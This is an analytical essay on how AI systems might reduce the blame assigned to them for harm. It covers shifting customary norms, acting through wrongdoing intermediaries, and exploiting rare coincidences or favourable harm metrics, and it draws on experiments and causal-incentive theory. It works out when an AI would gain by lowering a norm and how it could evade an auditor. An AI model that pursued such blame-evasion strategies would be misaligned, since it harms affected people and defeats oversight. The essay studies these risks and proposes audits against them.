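People usually cite Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman for this. They reported in 2009 that people charged with catching cheating were less likely to object when someone's conduct worsened gradually than when it worsened all at once. The finding deserves little weight on its own, because Harvard has since found research misconduct in other papers by Gino, who denies it. The drift calculation doesn't depend on the 2009 finding, because even a perfectly attentive observer would register 0.11 if they measured each tip against the custom of the day.

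### Where the move is likely to work

Participants in the experiments on pens and computers judged who caused a problem, so the results bear on the normality ordering. They suggest that an agent can't count on ordinary people to excuse a practice because it has become common. Participants didn't judge what anyone was due, so the experiments don't test the default utility. People could agree that the AI's short tip caused the waiter's loss and still feel, after years of 10 per cent tips, that he had no claim to more. The difference between American and European tipping makes this quite plausible.

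An automated audit is more vulnerable to this problem than a jury is. A program that estimates d from average outcomes, or ranks worlds by how often things happen, will excuse a common practice even if no human observer would. It would also clear an agent because of the agent's own bad habit, whereas participants in most of these studies took such a habit as a reason to hold the agent responsible.

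It is less certain that people would judge an AI system as they judged Professor Smith and John. *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* discusses evidence that breaking a moral norm affects causal judgments about agents but not about the inanimate objects they use. If people regard an AI as a tool, they may not hold its bad habits against it as they would a person's. Most people also have no better guide to what a machine is supposed to do than what it usually does, so a system that has always tipped short may seem to be working properly.

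## Could an AI change what is common, and would it have a reason to?

In the tipping example, the customary tip fell by one percentage point per bill for no stated reason, and the AI lowered its tips to match. The AI could cause such a fall only if it left a large share of all tips or if people copied it.

### A simple model of custom

Suppose that custom is simply the average tip and that AI systems pay a share s of all restaurant bills. Then

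custom = s × (AI's practice) + (1 − s) × (human practice).

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that s is 0.3, the AI tips 10 per cent and people tip 20 per cent. The custom is then 17 per cent. Measured against that custom, a $10 tip on a $100 bill does a harm of 0.07, down from 0.10. Human diners tip as they did before, and the average has fallen only because it includes the AI's own tips.

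The effect is bigger if people adjust to what they see. In the table, a round is the time people take to notice the current custom and respond to it.

| Round | People keep tipping 20% | People tip midway between custom and 20% | People copy custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 15.95 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 17 | 15.58 | 13.43 |
| 7 | 17 | 15.39 | 10.82 |
| Eventually | 17 | 15.38 | 10 |

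If people copy custom completely, the gap between the customary tip and the AI's 10 per cent is multiplied by 1 − s each round, where s is the AI's share. The share affects only how fast the customary tip falls, so an AI with a 5 per cent share would eventually bring it to the same level as one with 30 per cent, but would need 45 rounds rather than seven to get it below 11 per cent. In the middle column, the slide stops because people give some weight to their own idea of a fair tip.

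The AI in this table never changes its practice, whereas the AI in the earlier example always tipped one point below custom. If people copy custom, that AI lowers the customary tip by s points per round, where s is its share of all bills. It would have to pay every bill in the country to produce the earlier fall of one point per bill. With a 30 per cent share, it would take 34 rounds to lower the custom from 20 per cent to 10, and the custom would keep falling after that.

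An auditor could make this harder by using the median tip instead of the mean. If the AI leaves 30 per cent of the tips, all at 10 per cent, and people leave the rest at 20, the median is 20. It stays at 20 until the AI's share passes half, then drops to 10. In practice people's tips vary, which weakens the protection a little. If human tips are spread evenly between 15 and 25 per cent, an AI share of 30 per cent moves the median from 20 to about 17.9.

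Imitation weakens the median's resistance much more. Suppose each person copies one tip picked at random from the previous round. After a single round, 51 per cent of all tips are at 10 per cent (the AI's 30, plus 30 per cent of the other 70), so the median is 10 per cent too. If people copied the median instead, it would not move. So the median is safe only if people don't pick up the practice from the tips they happen to see.

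### What to count

The value of s varies by activity, because AI systems may do nearly all of one thing and almost none of another. MoltBook, a social network where only AI agents can post, is at one extreme. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a month in which 148,000 agents there wrote over a million posts and three million comments. Of the posts, 57.2 per cent were machine-readable entries for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which accounted for 96 per cent of posts on 9 February 2026.

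A program that treated the most frequent kind of post as normal would have classed the token posts as normal that day, but some agents objected. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities unrelated to it, and classed 305 of them as complaints, most of them direct. Some came from communities that the token posts had never reached.

How common a practice looks also depends on whether we count posts or communities. The practice was overwhelmingly normal when counted by post, but only 47 of the 160 communities that had nothing to do with such schemes received any token posts. An AI that acts very often in a few places will therefore look far more typical if we count actions rather than places.

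### How large a minority has to be

In the averaging model, every tip lowers the customary tip a little. But when people benefit from doing what others do, a small minority may have no effect on a convention until it passes a certain size.

The best-known test with people is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a whole group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

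In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, a majority adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure, and in their model the threshold is lower when people have shorter memories.

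Populations of language models show the same pattern, but the thresholds vary much more. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents (48 for one model) play a similar game with letters of the alphabet. Each agent saw only its own last few interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a shared letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. One model's population abandoned the weaker of two letters even without any of these added agents.

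For one pair of letters, individual agents with no memory chose each about equally often, but the groups still came to favour one. Testing a single AI system for a tendency towards some practice may therefore miss what many copies of it will do together.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same researchers, measured thresholds for every pair in a set of eight conventions. In populations of one DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of agents could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. If customs about harm behave like this, a few systems could introduce a practice that would take a majority to undo. Some harmful practices might instead be hard to introduce and never catch on. The experiments used arbitrary labels, so they don't show whether a practice like short tipping would be easy or hard to introduce.

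Other evidence suggests that one deviant system could not easily shift a norm among AI agents. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (Yashwanth YS, 2026) tested eight models on 100 scenarios and found that agents publicly went along with norms they privately opposed 64 to 94 per cent of the time. For seven of the eight models, a single open dissenter set off a wider change in fewer than 26 per cent of cases. But a lone dissenter has less influence than a committed minority, and the same conformity would help to keep a harmful practice in place once it was established.

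It is also unclear how closely any of these games resemble tipping. A player who uses the wrong name loses money at once, whereas a diner gains nothing by tipping the same as the next table. Thresholds of this kind are more likely where people have to coordinate, for example on how quickly a business should answer a complaint or what a standard contract should contain.

### Groups that mix people and AI

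The custom in the tipping example depends partly on what people do, so the most relevant experiments put people and AI together. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described an abstract shape over 40 rounds. Players met in random pairs, did not know whether a partner was human, and saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score. AI agents made up 0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75 per cent of the group.

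When agents made up 12.5 per cent of the group, agreement was slightly higher than in an all-human group, and the agents seemed to move towards the people's wording, though with only three agents the difference was not statistically significant. From 33.3 per cent upwards, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards the people's. Agreement was weaker than in the all-human group at 33.3 and 50 per cent, because neither side fully adapted to the other. It recovered at 75 per cent, but by then people were listing triangles and squares when they would otherwise have said that the shape looked like a sitting rabbit.

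Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents starting with similar descriptions, since they were all copies of one model, and changing their wording less than people did. A payment system that millions of customers use would share both features. A weaker model, which could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, had much less influence at the same 33.3 per cent share. When the stronger model's agents were instructed to keep their own wording, they had more influence over the group's concepts, but overall agreement fell. An AI that never adjusts, like the one in the table above, might therefore split a custom instead of replacing it.

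The numbers of participants imply that there was one group at each share of agents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. At a 33.3 per cent share, the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary scored 60.7 per cent. This score corrects for group size, so an equal contribution per head would have scored 50, and the result does not mean that the agents contributed nearly double their share.

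People in the AI-dominated group used the final description but agreed with it less than people in the group with few agents did. Inferring what people accept from what they do can therefore be misleading. A statistical norm had moved while support for it had weakened, and an audit of behaviour alone would have recorded a strong new convention.

An AI can also shift a person's judgments when there is no group to conform to. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. A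 new group, who started at 49.9 per cent, then answered for each set before seeing the classifier's answer. These first answers drifted to an average of 56.3 per cent "more sad", and to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. When people took the classifier's place, the bias did not grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3 per cent bias, it kept that bias, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. Tipping data are noisy too. If an AI trained on them came out one point lower than its human examples, and was then retrained on the new custom, the custom would slowly fall by s points per round, as described earlier.

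The two studies differ on whether people are influenced less when they know they are dealing with an AI. Glickman and Sharot's participants learned more bias from the classifier when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was a person. Chen and colleagues' participants were generally less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, except where AI agents were a large majority of the group. The tasks may explain the difference. Judging faces has a right answer, which people may expect a machine to be good at finding, whereas an abstract shape has no correct description. If so, labelling AI conduct would protect people from its influence better in matters of taste than in matters where they regard the AI as an expert, such as the normal rate of surgical complications.

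### When an agent gains by moving a norm

None of these systems had anything to gain from a changed norm. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent would gain. These are causal models with added nodes for decisions and for utilities that the agent tries to maximise.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) illustrates a control incentive with a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no control incentive on it because the decision cannot change it. There is also none on the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, because they don't affect the results.

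An agent has a control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, a situation can arise in which a different decision would have changed its expected utility through X alone. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive and applies it to a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. A system that maximises clicks may therefore gain by changing opinions, even though its designers only wanted it to cater to the opinions users already had.

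An AI that pays a penalty for registered harm is in the same position:

early tips → custom → penalty on later tips → utility

The first two arrows are both necessary. The first is missing if the AI's share is negligible and nobody copies it, and the second is missing if the penalty does not depend on current custom.

A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one, and even an agent with a control incentive may have a better option than moving the variable. Lowering the customary standard might save the AI money later but cost more than it saves. To tell whether it would, we need to know how the agent weighs its penalty against its other rewards.

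### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that make this kind of trade-off. Each agent maximises

utility = expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility,

where λ is the weight on responsibility for a bad outcome.

In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. If neither brakes, they crash. The probability of a crash is 0.6 if only car 2 brakes, 0.2 if only car 1 brakes, and 0.12 if both brake. A car's responsibility is the average of what its failure to brake adds to the risk when the other car brakes and when it doesn't. This is 0.64 for car 1 (the average of 0.48 and 0.8) and 0.24 for car 2 (the average of 0.08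 and 0.4). Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping.

Mu and Najib also calculate a stable pair of strategies for λ = 10, in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. These figures look unreliable because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24 above. If we instead use the definitions and subtract the penalty for a crash from each car's payoff, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does unless λ is above 24. Braking delays car 2 so much, and helps so little, that a moderate penalty does not make it brake.

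This model does not represent custom. Responsibility depends on what would have happened if the cars had acted differently, and reckless driving by other cars would not reduce it, however common it became. The agents therefore have no norm to shift. Mu and Najib leave combining their measure with systems of norms to future work.

The situation changes if the AI is penalized for harm measured against custom. Suppose it loses a dollar of utility for every dollar it tips and another $1.50 for every dollar its tip falls short of custom. While custom is fixed at 20 per cent, its best choice on a $100 bill is to tip $20, because each dollar it saves by tipping less adds $1.50 in penalties.

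Now suppose custom responds as in the last column of the table, where the AI pays 30 per cent of bills. If the AI tips $10 on the first bill, it loses $25 instead of $20. Custom then falls to 17 per cent, so the AI can tip $17 from then on without a penalty. It has lost $42 after two bills, compared with $40 if it had tipped normally, and $59 after three, compared with $60. It saves another $3 on every later bill.

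In general, tipping short once pays off when

n × s > λ − 1,

where n is the number of later bills and λ is the penalty per dollar, here 1.5. An AI with a 30 per cent share needs two later bills. One with 5 per cent needs more than ten, and one with 0.01 per cent needs more than 5,000. A small system would bear the whole penalty for its short tip while nearly all of the savings went to other diners. The incentive is therefore strongest for a system that handles a large part of some activity and whose rewards extend well into the future. A higher penalty helps, but against a patient enough system it only delays the point at which lowering custom pays.

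### Drift without planning

An AI could lower the customary standard of conduct because it had worked out that a lower standard would help excuse its own behaviour. It could also lower the standard without representing it at all, if its training happened to favour systems whose behaviour had that effect.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like, or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive can be present but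 stay hidden until someone changes the training method.

One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Standard training mostly gave this result. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners often began to cooperate, even though each still learned only from immediate rewards. Those that happened to cooperate had better scores, so they were more likely to be copied.

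The same could happen with tips. Suppose copies of a payment system run in separate cities, each trained to do well only on the current bill. A copy that happened to tip $10 on its first bill would be $5 behind after that bill but $1 ahead after three. If the developers kept the copies with the best totals after three bills, they would unintentionally select for a lower customary tip.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing people a topic increases their interest in it, so some drift was inevitable and only the extra drift is informative. This extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that better systems may be more prone to the problem. The researchers tried to prevent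 it by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its environment, another would benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops the theory of incentives further with a formal account of intention, on which an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. Intention and control incentives share the same graphical test, so a diagram of the tipping system could show that lowering custom might be useful to it, but not whether it lowered custom on purpose. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) raises the concern for language models and cites the work on auto-induced shift.

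There appears to be no documented case of an AI changing a norm to escape blame for harm. In the experiments with mixed groups, AI systems moved a convention, but no penalty depended on it. The simulated recommender could gain from changing people, but it was rewarded for accuracy, and nobody was judging it for harm.

Researchers could bring the two together in an experiment that trains two copies of a payment system in simulated towns, penalising one for harm measured against current custom and the other for harm measured against the original custom. If tips fell much further in the first town, the likely reason would be that the penalty there depended on current custom. Researchers could then tell the first system, truthfully, that its tips would no longer affect custom. It should go back to tipping normally if it had been lowering custom deliberately, but would probably keep tipping less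 if training had merely favoured the habit.

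## Does another agent's wrongdoing clear the AI that led to it?

An AI can seem less of a cause of harm without changing any norm, if the harm comes about through someone else who breaks one. It needs neither a large share of an activity nor imitators for this. In the pen story, the assistant seemed less of a cause of the problem because the professor broke the rule. Psychologists call this effect supersession, and courts relied on something like it long before anyone measured it.

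### Anne's gasoline and Bob's cigarette

Halpern and Hitchcock model the legal doctrine of intervening causes with an example based on a 1910 American case. Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. Anne's act counts in law as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously. As they describe the doctrine, people are not causally responsible for an outcome if their act led to it only through a later agent's deliberate action or a very improbable event.

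The fire would not start without both the gasoline and the cigarette, whatever Bob's motive, so the difference has to come from the normality ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock base theirs on the law's scale of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, which rises from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm. They treat worse states of mind as less typical. Bob's carelessness in not noticing the gasoline is therefore the most typical fault, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice.

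Each person's witness removes that person's fault and keeps the other's. When Bob is careless, his carelessness is more typical than Anne's negligence. Anne's witness, which keeps his carelessness, is therefore more normal than his, and she is more of a cause. When Bob is malicious, Anne's witness keeps his malice and is less normal than his, so he is more of a cause.

Anne spilled the same gasoline in the same way both times, and she remains a cause in the second case because a world with a malicious Bob and a careful Anne is still more normal than one where both are at fault. So the framework only ranks her lower as a cause, whereas the legal doctrine clears her completely. In practice, this difference disappears if a court or an auditing program names only the top-ranked cause.

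An AI judged in this way would seem less responsible for harm when the person it led to act behaved worse. Suppose it negligently gave the same hazardous advice to a careless user and a malicious one, and both did the same damage. The AI would be judged the main cause in the first case and a lesser cause in the second. If its developers trained it on such verdicts, they would give it a reason to prefer malicious users.

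### Remote causes

An improbable series of events can weaken a causal verdict even if nobody else does anything wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case from 1877. As they tell it, somebody negligently lit a match aboard a ship, the match set fire to a cask of rum, and the ship burned. Lloyd's, the insurer, suffered a large loss, and a financially ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that the match was not a cause of his death. (A case with "Regina" in its name is normally a criminal prosecution, so the widow's claim may owe more to legal philosophers than to the court.)

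In their model, the suicide needs both the financial loss and an executive who was already unstable. The loss needs the ship to burn and Lloyd's to have insured it, and so on back to the match. They treat the match, the nearby rum, the other flammable material, the insurance and the instability as atypical. The witness for the match is a world where nobody lights it but the other four atypical conditions remain. All four must remain because the match would have made no difference without any one of them. The witness for the loss needs only the executive's instability, which makes it a much more normal world, so the loss is a better cause of the death than the match. The match is a weaker cause because it needed so many abnormal conditions, and a long series of ordinary steps would weaken it much less.

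Each abnormal condition that helps a planner escape a verdict also makes the plan less likely to succeed. If each of the four conditions independently has a one in ten chance of holding, lighting the match leads to the death once in 10,000 attempts. The planner could improve the odds by supplying the rum and the flammable material, but then both would be absent from a world where the planner refrains. That makes the planner's witness more normal and the planner more of a cause.

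A well-informed planner could instead wait until all the conditions happened to hold. The plan would then succeed regularly, though the conditions would be as abnormal as before. An AI monitoring thousands of situations at once would find such coincidences more often than a person could. Treating the match-lighter as malicious instead of negligent doesn't help, because neither witness contains a lit match, so their ranking stays the same. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a record showing that the AI acts only when the rare conditions hold.

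### Experiments on supersession

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that because the women were negligent, the defendant had not caused the injuries. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) takes this case as its starting point. The case goes further than the example of Anne and Bob because mere negligence was enough to clear the earlier agent.

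In one of their four experiments, 120 people read about Billy and Suzy, who both log in to a company's central computer at 9 a.m. Neither login alone would have had any effect, but together they unexpectedly delete some e-mails. Suzy always has permission to log in. When Billy had permission too, average agreement that Suzy caused the deletion was 4.12 out of 7. When the company had forbidden Billy to log in at that time, average agreement fell to 2.13.

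One explanation is that people blame Billy and then look for a way to excuse everyone else. To test this, the researchers told some participants that the deleted e-mails contained important customer information and others that they contained dangerous viruses. Deleting viruses needs no excuse, but with the virus e-mails Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

In another experiment, the abnormal event was an unlikely dice roll, which was nobody's fault. A player wins a board game by getting heads on a coin flip and a high enough total on two dice. When almost any roll would do, people rated the statement that he won because of the coin flip at 5.19. When he needed a 12 and rolled it, they rated the statement at 2.88. An unlikely event can therefore supersede a cause much as a wrongful act can.

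Kominsky and colleagues explain these results by what people imagine. Suzy's login was enough to delete the e-mails only because Billy also logged in. When he breaks a rule by doing so, people readily imagine him keeping it, and in that imagined case Suzy's login is not enough. Her connection to the result then seems to depend on a fluke. The effect disappeared in a version of a similar story where either person's act would have been enough, which supports this explanation.

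How much another agent's wrongdoing protects an agent depends on how much of a cause it would otherwise have seemed. In Livengood and colleagues' similar story of the computer crash, Lauren's causal rating barely fell when Jane broke the policy, but people had hardly seen Lauren as a cause in the first place.

A bigger reservation is that nothing Suzy did led Billy to log in, so the experiments resemble an AI that happens to act alongside a wrongdoer more than one that leads someone else to do wrong. Kominsky and colleagues cite earlier studies of causal chains, in which people judged the first agent to be less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily. These studies are closer to the case of an AI working through someone else, but they didn't vary whether the second act was wrong.

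### Why a normal act gains more

The formula for causal strength in the earlier discussion of frequency comes from *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017), which derives it from a hypothesis about how people judge causes. On this hypothesis, someone who wonders whether act C caused an outcome imagines a few alternative situations. The more normal C is, the more often they imagine it happening. P(C) is the proportion of the imagined situations in which C happens.

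When they imagine C not happening, they check whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it happening, they check whether it was sufficient. If the outcome needs both C and another act A, the proportion of successful checks works out to the earlier formula, with P(C) and P(A) in place of the two frequencies:

strength = 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)).

Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine an act more often when it is common and when it is right, so P depends on both. Forbidding an act therefore lowers its P even if everyone does it.

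Suppose a normal act has P = 0.9 and an abnormal one has P = 0.1. The table shows the causal strength of an AI's act when the harm also requires someone else's act.

| AI's own act | Other act normal | Other act abnormal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Abnormal | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

The other agent's wrongdoing reduces how much people see the AI as a cause. The reduction equals P(C), the probability that people imagine the AI acting, times the drop in P(A), the probability that they imagine the other agent acting. It is nine times as large when the AI's own act is normal as when it is abnormal. When the AI's act is abnormal, people mostly imagine the AI refraining, and then the outcome doesn't depend on what the other agent does.

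The table also shows how this move could combine with making a practice seem normal. When an AI acts abnormally alongside someone who acts normally, the strength is 0.99. Making the AI's act normal lowers this by 0.08, and so does replacing the other agent with a wrongdoer, but doing both lowers it by 0.80. A regulator who tested each move separately would conclude that neither made much difference.

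Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,008 participants in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* and found the pattern in the formula. Their 2022 paper, *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, gives a fuller account, based on an experiment with 1,000 people and another with 3,000. In one of the stories, a library has two copies of a new book, and Sam and Brook take one each. Each of them either borrows the book properly or, being barred from borrowing by late fees, slips it into a bag. Participants rated whether Sam had caused the library to run out of copies.

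Across the stories in the first experiment, wrongdoing by the other person lowered the agent's rating by 0.88 points out of 7 when the agent had behaved properly, and by 0.43 when the agent had also done wrong. The second experiment concerned parts of a machine or an organism that were or weren't working as they should, and the falls were 1.49 and 0.92. (These figures are safer than the paper's overall averages for the other agent's conduct, which are identical for the two experiments and in one of them contradict the text.)

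So the effect is real but much smaller than the nine-to-one ratio in the table. Under the formula, the ratio between the two falls equals the ratio between the P of a proper act and the P of an improper one. If ratings rise in proportion to causal strength, this ratio was about 2.0 and 1.6 in the experiments. Behaving properly roughly doubled the benefit of another person's wrongdoing, but in the first experiment that benefit was still less than one point on a seven-point scale.

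### Direct and total harm

Supersession changes who counts as the main cause, but not every definition of harm depends on that. Under Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition, which has no normality ordering, the malice of the person who acts between the AI and the outcome does not reduce the harm attributed to the AI.

Richens and colleagues also leave other people's malice out of the calculation, but they measure harm along different causal paths, and the choice of path can matter just as much. Suppose an AI sends a man a message about his neighbour, and he responds by wrecking the neighbour's car, which he would not have done without the message. The neighbour's utility is 1 if the car is intact and 0 if it is wrecked, and the AI's default action is to send nothing.

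We calculate the direct harm by replacing the message with the default action while keeping the man's behaviour as it actually was. The car is wrecked either way, so the direct harm is 0. We calculate the total harm by letting his behaviour change as well. He then leaves the car alone, so the total harm is 1. An AI that does harm only through other agents will always have a direct harm of 0, even if it can predict exactly how they will respond.

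Even the total harm is 0 if the auditor's default is to send every message of this type. The man's response may also be uncertain. If he had a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the car anyway and the message raises it to 30 per cent, the expected total harm is 0.2, provided that the message never stops him from wrecking the car when he otherwise would have.

Auditors should not always use total harm, which fails in an example from Richens and colleagues. A man has two dollars. Alice, a thief, steals one of them just before Eve, a more effective thief, would have taken both. The total harm of Alice's theft is 0 because she left him better off than Eve would have. Its direct harm is 1, which fits the common view that robbing someone harms him.

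Richens and colleagues compare this with a second story, in which Eve has captured a man and is about to torture him to death. Alice cannot stop Eve, but she can shoot the man first so that he dies painlessly. The causal model is the same as in the theft, with a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of 0, but here they think total harm is the right measure, because Alice shoots the man to spare him the torture. They conclude that neither measure is right for every case and that the choice depends on what the judge wants to know.

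An AI, or its lawyers, could therefore favour whichever measure is lower. An auditor could calculate both and investigate whenever either is above zero. This would catch the theft and the message to the neighbour. It would also flag the painless shooting, but it seems reasonable to ask someone who has shot a prisoner for an explanation.

### If the AI meant it to happen

Anne did not want a fire. If she had spilled the gasoline so that Bob would set it alight, her act would rank equally with his malice on the *mens rea* scale. Bob's witness would then include Anne's malicious act, and hers would include his. Neither world would be more normal than the other, so the two would be equally good causes. If she had planned on Bob being merely careless, she would be a much better cause than Bob. Her intent affects the comparison because Bob's witness still includes what she did, whereas neither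 witness in the Faulkner example includes the match.

The law can also hold people liable when they work through others. In common-law countries, if an act was wrong because it risked someone else's wrongdoing, that wrongdoing usually does not excuse it. A decorator who agrees to lock a house and leaves it open can be liable for what a thief takes. Criminal law treats someone who uses an innocent agent, such as a child or a person they have deceived, as having committed the crime personally. Asking somebody to commit a crime is often an offence, called solicitation, even if they refuse, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the request caused anything.

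The rule about innocent agents has a parallel in the normality ordering. A nurse who injects a poison that an AI has labelled as medicine is acting as a reasonable nurse would, so her act is not abnormal enough to supersede the AI's. The AI benefits from supersession only if the intermediary is at fault. This constrains the AI, because people who are willing to do wrong are rarer than people who follow plausible instructions, and probably less dependable.

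These replies rely on knowing what the AI foresaw or intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* has a test for intention that doesn't require reading the AI's mind. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

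On this definition, an agent that intends an end also intends the steps it needs to reach it. A robot that has to buy beans, run an espresso machine and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends all of these things. Likewise, an AI that sends its message because it benefits from the wrecked car intends what the man does. An investigator could test this by simulating a case in which the man is certain to wreck the car even without the message. If the AI then stops sending the message, it was sending it to bring about the damage.

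The definition deliberately excludes side effects, even nearly certain ones. Suppose the AI sends inflammatory messages because they keep people reading, and some readers predictably attack their neighbours. The AI gains nothing from the attacks and does not intend them. On Halpern and Hitchcock's scale, an agent that knew about this risk would be reckless, which is less abnormal than malice, so the attackers would still count as better causes than the AI. This may be the most likely way for an AI to benefit from supersession, since it requires no plan to escape blame.

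### How people judge an AI behind a crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about cases in which a person and an AI both contribute to a crime. In every version, bank accounts are hacked and the account holders lose money. The researchers varied who gave the instruction, who did the hacking, and whether the instruction mentioned hacking. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100.

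| Instruction | Instructor's rating | Hacker's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells person to hack accounts | 56 | 84 |
| Person tells AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI tells person to make money, person chooses hacking | 27 | 93 |

Participants rated an AI that told a person to commit the crime 26 points lower than a person who told an AI to commit it. When the AI gave the instruction, they put the likelihood of the losses at about 31 out of 100 without the AI and 23 without the person, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recognised that the crime depended on both, but still saw the person as the main cause.

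Swapping the roles changed the hacker as well as the instructor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being an AI. The AI may have been rated lower because a human came after it in the chain and was free to refuse. Carro and Lagnado lean towards this kind of explanation. They suggest that people see an AI as needing little more than a prompt to act, but think a person could have come up with the crime alone. They also cite research in which both parties were human and people generally saw the one who carried out the act as the cause. A version in which one person instructs another to hack the accounts would have helped separate the two explanations.

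In another of their studies, the intermediary was also a machine. A user asked for money, a language model decided on hacking, and a separate software agent carried it out under the model's direction. The language model was rated 69 and the software agent 78. The closest comparison is the AI that told a person to hack accounts, which was rated 56. The stories and participants were different, but the figures fit the idea that an AI gets more protection from a human intermediary than from another machine. The user was rated only 25, compared with 51 when a single AI had done everything, so splitting the AI's work in two helped the user more than it helped the AI.

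The researchers also added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in security tests that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. A malicious user then ordered the hacking. Under the doctrine of intervening causes as Halpern and Hitchcock describe it, the user's deliberate crime should have cleared the company. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the company, but the difference was not significant.

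When the company had skipped the tests and the user had asked only for money, people rated the company about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. Mentioning the company lowered the user's rating but had little effect on the AI's. So people may judge an AI leniently when it acts through a person without being lenient toward its maker, which matters because courts can order the maker to pay. This is less reassuring when nobody goes to court, for instance if developers train the AI on people's ratings of who caused a harm.

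All of this evidence comes from brief stories about one type of crime, and the stories stated what everyone had contributed. In a real investigation, people might not know that an AI had given the instruction.

### Third parties in Claude's constitution

Developers can also give an AI guidance that treats it as less responsible for harm that comes about through other people's choices. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of the model's training. In an unofficial online copy, the chapter *Avoiding harm* generally treats harms that Claude causes directly as worse than harms it facilitates through the free actions of a third party.

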